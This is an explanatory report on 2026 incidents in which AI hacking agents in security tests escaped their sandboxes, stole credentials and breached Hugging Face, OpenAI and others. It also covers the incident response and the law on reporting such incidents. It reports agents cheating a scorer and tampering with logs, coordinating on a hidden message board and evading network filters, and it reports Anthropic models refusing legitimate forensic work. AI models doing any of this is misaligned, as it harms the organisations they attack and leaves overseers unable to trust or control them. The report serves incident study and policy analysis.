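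The attackers' timing probably made this worse. By noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the recorded actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. One of Hugging Face's first improvements was to get serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests weekend cover had been weak.

The company cut off the agents' network access on Monday, about 58 hours after they first got secrets out of one of its servers. It told the public three days later and advised users to replace their access tokens.

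On 17 July OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which agents in a later round of tests broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without the later attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what its agents had done the week before.

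OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident.

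Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. If they had these details by 17 July, the two companies could have identified the source three days earlier by exchanging technical evidence. A company running hacking agents has reason to compare server addresses, even though a customer asking about its own data normally would not.

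### Reconstructing what the agents did

Hugging Face worked from its own logs and some of the attacking agents' logs. The agents had taken over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and had used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from this base while stopping the attack. Most victims can't expect to obtain the attacker's records.

Investigators matched the two sets and reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. The busiest day had 7,677, or more than five a minute. Most actions failed, but investigators still had to separate them from the ones that did harm.

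The agents had also split up, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agents' encryption key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets found in the first search, most of the stolen ones would have kept working. Instead, it began replacing passwords and keys more widely as a precaution.

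Language models did much of the analysis. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. A drill could have revealed the refusals before the emergency.

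Good records also helped establish what the agents had not done. Network logs ruled out large-scale copying of one internal database, and comparing published software packages with their expected checksums showed no tampering. A company without such records could say only that it had found no evidence of further damage.

The attacker looked like a single agent to Hugging Face, whose timeline describes it that way. OpenAI's records showed a much larger group. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined these records over six days at OpenAI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used the message board. According to noze, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about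 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The message board was valuable evidence as well as the means of coordination. OpenAI combined it with other records to build a timeline starting on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory. OpenAI also searched the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working on a task, for signs of cheating and unauthorised communication.

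Some of the agents' records may be unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheat, partly by tampering with logs. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined contained faked material. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

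Both statements could be true if the logging system accurately recorded false results that agents had printed. An investigator can check for this by comparing the transcript with records the agent can't write to, such as the network's connection log.

OpenAI set some of the limits on the outside investigation. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as covering 7 to 13 July, while the published report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Investigators would have to determine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would address the cause.

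### Containing the agents at OpenAI

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's systems. By 14:43 they had stolen access tokens and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Just over an hour later, they took control of the machine underneath their sandbox.

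They did this through a recently published Linux flaw that already had a public exploit. OpenAI had therefore left a research machine exposed to a known flaw while running agents designed to exploit such flaws. Faster patching would have closed this route, although the agents had also found several flaws that nobody knew about.

An earlier cleanup had also missed a signing key that previous agents had left in Artifactory's storage. A different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack found the key, which let its agents create new administrator passes whenever they needed them. The key was equivalent to the copied note in the law firm's poisoned memory.

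Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted quickly and on a large scale. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages. That day they also blocked all ExploitGym runs and cut off outgoing network access for the research workloads. Broad first restrictions like these suit an attack whose route isn't yet clear.

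Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI had recorded every workload using the research model's family as stopped by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. However, it found another version still running on 29 July. A complete inventory of model versions would have helped.

OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the research model and restricted access to them, rather than trying to repair the model and return it to use. This is a much surer form of eradication than retraining, but few companies could do it to a model their customers depend on.

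### Repairs and the two training pauses

The companies fixed the flaws in their ordinary software with standard patches. JFrog fixed Artifactory, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes. Hugging Face closed the faulty routes in its dataset processing and rebuilt the affected servers. It also blocked ordinary workloads from reaching the service from which the agents had taken cloud credentials.

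OpenAI's repairs to its test environment go further than the patch of 5 July. Risky code must now run in a separate virtual machine, behind two independent layers of network controls. The company is also replacing or restricting shared services like Artifactory, so one flaw should no longer be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alerts. Programs now monitor agents' reasoning and actions in more of its training and testing, and severe alerts go to staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They would now need a good reason to continue a test like the one on 27 June, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it.

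A 30-minute limit applied to the alert of 19 July would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But responders couldn't pause the activity until they had worked out that the alert came from ExploitGym. OpenAI is building a tool that can find and stop tests by model or task, which should shorten this step. It is also working on stopping tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

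OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its searches for that kind of behaviour. Detecting a replay of a known attack is much easier than detecting a new one, especially if later agents reveal less in their reasoning.

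On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The pause gave staff time to strengthen controls without new risks from the affected training.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit which internet addresses it could look up, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved access to tools. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this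 broader pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so the escape may not have been the only reason.

The network repairs had therefore failed to contain every agent, less than a month after the largest run resumed. The consequences seem to have been much smaller, since querying a chatbot is far less serious than taking over another company's servers. OpenAI also stopped the run itself, whereas in July the victim discovered the attack first. This suggests that detection and response improved somewhat, but one incident is weak evidence, and an agent with a different task might have done more damage with the same access.

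### Three other breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's tests of hacking ability had also led to real attacks. Anthropic later halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

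The second case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took between one and three months to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

O'Brien's example in his Dublin talk was the September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. The defenders reportedly detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it.

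The table puts the four cases together, with separate rows for Hugging Face and OpenAI because their responses started at different times.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to contain | Time to notify | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | At most 58 hours | About 58 hours after the first leak | Public disclosure 3 days after containment | Entry routes closed by 16 July |
| OpenAI, same breach | 9 days | Tests blocked within about a day of the alert; last model version stopped after 10 days | Hugging Face the day OpenAI made the connection; the public a day later | Software patched; another agent reached the internet on 20 September |
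| Anthropic, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 4 months from the earliest breach to public disclosure | Unknown |
| Medicare, June | 1 to 3 months | Unknown | 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it | Unknown |
| Dutch institute, September | 19 minutes | About 28 hours | Unknown | Unknown |

These figures can't be used to rank the responses. The Hugging Face figure starts at the first confirmed leak from its servers, while the Anthropic figure runs from the earliest of three breaches to a single announcement. The Dutch institute's detection time, the fastest, isn't comparable with OpenAI's slow one, because the institute was watching its own systems, while OpenAI had to discover an attack on someone else's.

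The sample is also biased, because it contains only breaches that somebody noticed and made public. Undetected attacks would lengthen the average time to detection, but they can't appear in the table. Four cases also can't show how often AI systems cause breaches, or whether companies that follow CoSAI's or Microsoft's advice recover sooner. Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved, which have reason to make their response look good. An ordinary law firm would have fewer specialists than any AI developer and probably no access to the attacker's logs.

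### Technical and organisational delays

Some of the delays had technical causes. Nobody could have patched the unknown flaws in Artifactory before the agents used them. Encryption hid most of the stolen secrets from a simple search, and the number of actions made manual reconstruction impractical. Refusals by Anthropic's models also slowed Hugging Face down, although the company could have prepared an alternative.

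The longest delays that the companies' accounts explain had mostly organisational causes. An OpenAI team had seen the message board about eight weeks before the company connected its agents with the attack. Responders saw it again on 27 June, and on 5 July they found that agents had administrator access. Each time, OpenAI had enough information to justify stopping the tests for longer, but the people who saw the signs either didn't have all the relevant information or didn't think a longer stop was necessary. Better detection software would have given the same people another alert to assess.

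The Dutch figures show most clearly how a late response prolongs an incident. If the three periods followed one another, about two thirds of the 28 hours passed after the attack was detected and before the defenders began to respond. Starting within an hour of the alert would have saved 18 hours, assuming containment still took nine, while instant detection would have saved 19 minutes. The cause of the delay is unknown, and a missing tool may have contributed. But a team that can detect an attack in 19 minutes probably has more to gain from an on-call rota and permission to act than from a faster detector.

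In the Medicare case, the delay before OpenAI learned of the access may have had a technical cause, since it is hard to find one agent's actions among millions of records. The further delay before it told the government looks more organisational. Checking the facts takes time, but a company can send a first warning while still investigating, as OpenAI did in July when it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before it understood how the two cases were connected.

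## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how soon

After an AI incident, an organisation may have to tell the people whose data leaked, the companies that supply or use the AI system, and one or more regulators. It should often also warn other organisations that the same attack could hit. The law sets deadlines for some of these notices, and the rest depend on contracts and goodwill. Notice can come long after an incident, as it did when OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access.

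Laws written for AI incidents are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Most companies are more likely to have to report under older rules on data breaches and critical infrastructure, which apply whether or not AI was involved.

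### The main legal duties

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Model provider to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same | Providers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
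| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | System provider to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, but probably little effect before December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
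| New York RAISE Act | The same | Large developer to a state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Organisation responsible for the data to the data protection authority, and to the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for the people | May 2018 |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Significant incident in a covered sector, such as energy or health | Operator to the national cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report, a month more for the final one | National laws, due by October 2024 |
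| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident at a covered operator | Operator to CISA | 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment | Only once CISA's final rule takes effect |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The article sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice does, counted from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

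The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. According to A&O Shearman, the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 narrows one of them by making an infringement of fundamental rights reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale.

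Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, Hunton reports. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it probably applies to few systems until then.

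SB 53 has a much higher threshold than the data protection rules. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
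- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The public can't use California's records law to obtain it.

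New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than the AI Act's for most harms, but the code of practice allows only two days when critical infrastructure fails, and the GDPR has required reports within 72 hours since 2018. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* therefore overstates the difference when it presents New York's deadline as stricter than anything European developers face at home. The deadline also matters less if hardly any incidents meet the reporting threshold.

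The GDPR deadline may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. In the United States, every state also has its own law on notifying people whose data has leaked, and the deadlines differ.

### A leak from a hotel's email assistant

Suppose a hotel group in Ireland uses an email assistant that a start-up built on another company's model. A stranger's email causes the assistant to send him guests' booking details. (The case is invented.)

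| Time | What people know | Which clocks are running |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The mail system has flagged a message to an unfamiliar address | None yet. The hotel turns off the send tool and investigates |
| Monday 15:00 | The message contained names and passport numbers | The GDPR's 72 hours begin. The hotel alerts the start-up |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The start-up has found the injected email and tells the model's provider | The provider's five days begin, if the leak is serious enough for the code of practice |
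| Thursday 15:00 | The leak covers at least 1,200 guests, and staff are still searching other mailboxes | The hotel's report to the data protection authority is due |
| Sunday 10:00 | The total is 3,400 guests, and the same email has reached two other hotel companies | The provider's report is due, if it owes one |

European regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The hotel can therefore take a few hours to check the first alert, but not several days. On Thursday it doesn't yet know the full number of guests or whether other mailboxes contain the email. The GDPR lets organisations provide information in stages, so the hotel should report the 1,200 known so far, say that the search continues and send the rest later. If it waited for the final figure, it would miss the deadline by almost three days.

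Guests are not guaranteed notice within 72 hours. But stolen passport numbers probably put them at high risk, so the hotel must write to them without undue delay, and it should write to the first 1,200 as soon as it has their names. Guests need to know what leaked and how to protect themselves, but not how the attack was worded.

If the start-up discovers the leak, it must tell the hotel without undue delay, and the hotel's 72 hours normally begin when the hotel hears. The start-up might therefore take a week to tell the hotel without making the hotel's report late, while the guests remain unaware. The hotel can prevent this delay with a contract that requires notice within, say, 24 hours.

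The AI laws add little here. An ordinary email assistant is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply even after the postponement. Agent Liability EU describes another AI Act rule, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider immediately about a risk to health, safety or rights. That rule would not apply either, for the same reason. It is unclear whether the model's provider must report under Article 55, because an incident affecting 3,400 guests may or may not count as large-scale harm. The American AI laws don't apply, since nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. If the victim were a hospital covered by NIS2 and the incident were significant, the hospital would have to send a first warning by Tuesday at 15:00.

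No duty in the table requires anyone to warn the start-up's other customers before their own data leaks. The start-up should still tell them on Tuesday, because that morning they could still search for the email and turn off the send tool.

### Incidents the AI laws may miss

The Hugging Face breach showed how much the American reporting threshold leaves out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically and that three of the four kinds require actual harm. The breach could therefore qualify only as the fourth kind, deception. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test was designed to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke this behaviour. The hardest condition to meet was a materially greater catastrophic risk,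 because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before outside researchers reported that agents had tampered with logs to get their cheating accepted. The reported tampering strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the breach fell below the threshold.

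The definition is also circular in practice, because a developer may need weeks of investigation to decide whether a model deceived it, but governments want the report partly so they can ask for that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would make unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures reportable before anyone is hurt, and would let regulators adjust the list. This would produce many more reports, some trivial. The extra work for developers seems acceptable, since a report under SB 53 needs only a few sentences, but someone in government would have to read all the reports.

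In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. No court has yet ruled on the Commission's reading.

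Another weakness is that the deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can still meet every deadline. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, which would have met even a 72-hour limit, but the nine days before the discovery would not have counted.

### Sharing information with other defenders

Voluntary sharing can reach the organisations that the legal duties leave out. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, sets out what a company should include when it chooses to report an AI incident or flaw, and how CISA passes the information to partners in government and industry. The playbook relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. That law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress at first revived it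 only for short periods, so a company should check that the protection is in force before relying on it.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run an AI incident-sharing scheme since 2024. Companies submit accounts of attacks, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing them to other participants. A hotel can then describe an email that injected instructions into its AI assistant without announcing that it lost guests' data. But removing too much can make an account useless, because other companies need to know what kind of assistant was attacked and what the email looked like.

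The large AI developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge how much information is shared through any of these channels, because most of it is confidential. A small deployer will usually hear about an attack from its supplier, if at all.

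OpenAI took a more public approach on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions or safety limits, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, with no fixed limit for complex cases.

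The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have been one of the complex cases. The incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. A fixed deadline for a short first notice would solve this without rushing the full report.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. The oldest dated from October 2025, when a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. OpenAI says it hopes other developers will adopt similar standards. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

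### Whether to disclose early or wait

Early disclosure lets others protect themselves, but it can also teach more attackers a method that still works. Suppose attackers use a flaw in an AI assistant to steal data from five companies a day, and the fix will take ten days (these figures are invented). If the supplier says nothing, 50 companies lose data. If it privately warns all its customers and 70% of them turn off the vulnerable feature after the first day, the total falls to about 19.

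If the supplier publishes the details instead and attacks increase tenfold, about 185 companies lose data, even though the same 70% protect themselves. With these figures, publication is better than silence only if attacks grow less than 2.7-fold.

Whether to publish therefore depends largely on how many attackers already know the method. If nearly all of them do, publishing leads to few extra attacks and warns customers that a private list would miss. A private warning can also leak, as the details of PHP2Shell did.

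Any delay in disclosure should have an end date, because the supplier may never completely fix a flaw in a model's behaviour. There is also less reason for secrecy when customers can protect themselves by turning off a tool, or when the provider has already repaired a hosted product for everyone.

In staged disclosure, the supplier first tells the customers who can act and the regulators who need to know. It then tells the public that an incident has happened and what to do, leaving out anything that would help an attacker repeat it. It publishes the technical account once a fix or a reliable mitigation is in place.

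The 2026 breaches followed roughly this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI published a short statement on the Hugging Face breach five weeks before its technical report. Arnold and Llerena suggest writing such stages into law, with a simple notice first when a full report would distract the people containing the incident. The GDPR and NIS2 already work this way.

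### Compliance and enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. The office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another channel for companies that build on somebody else's model, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on providers reporting themselves.

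The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In some of the requests, the Commission asked how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release.

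Two OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the duty to report still is. In spring 2026, its agents took over a disused German wiki and left about 18,000 posts there over two months, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI knew but did not disclose the episode because it didn't consider it a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

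The other incident was an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages. In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the intrusion and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The act doesn't say exactly how severe an incident must be to require a report, so the lack of one isn't clear evidence of a violation.

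ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by November the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which of them took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies do file reports but that Brussels lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, which a reporting deadline can't fix.

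California has gone further, but under older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the breach one of 80 known incidents. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports Bonta's complaint that the company gave too little detail about dozens of the others. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has worked openly to understand the problem. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

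OpenAI had asked California in August to extend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This would cover the behaviour seen at Hugging Face, but it would help the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

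California has not yet published the number of incident reports made under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymised and will combine all the incidents the office has reviewed. It may cover very few if developers and officials keep interpreting the reporting threshold as they did for Hugging Face.
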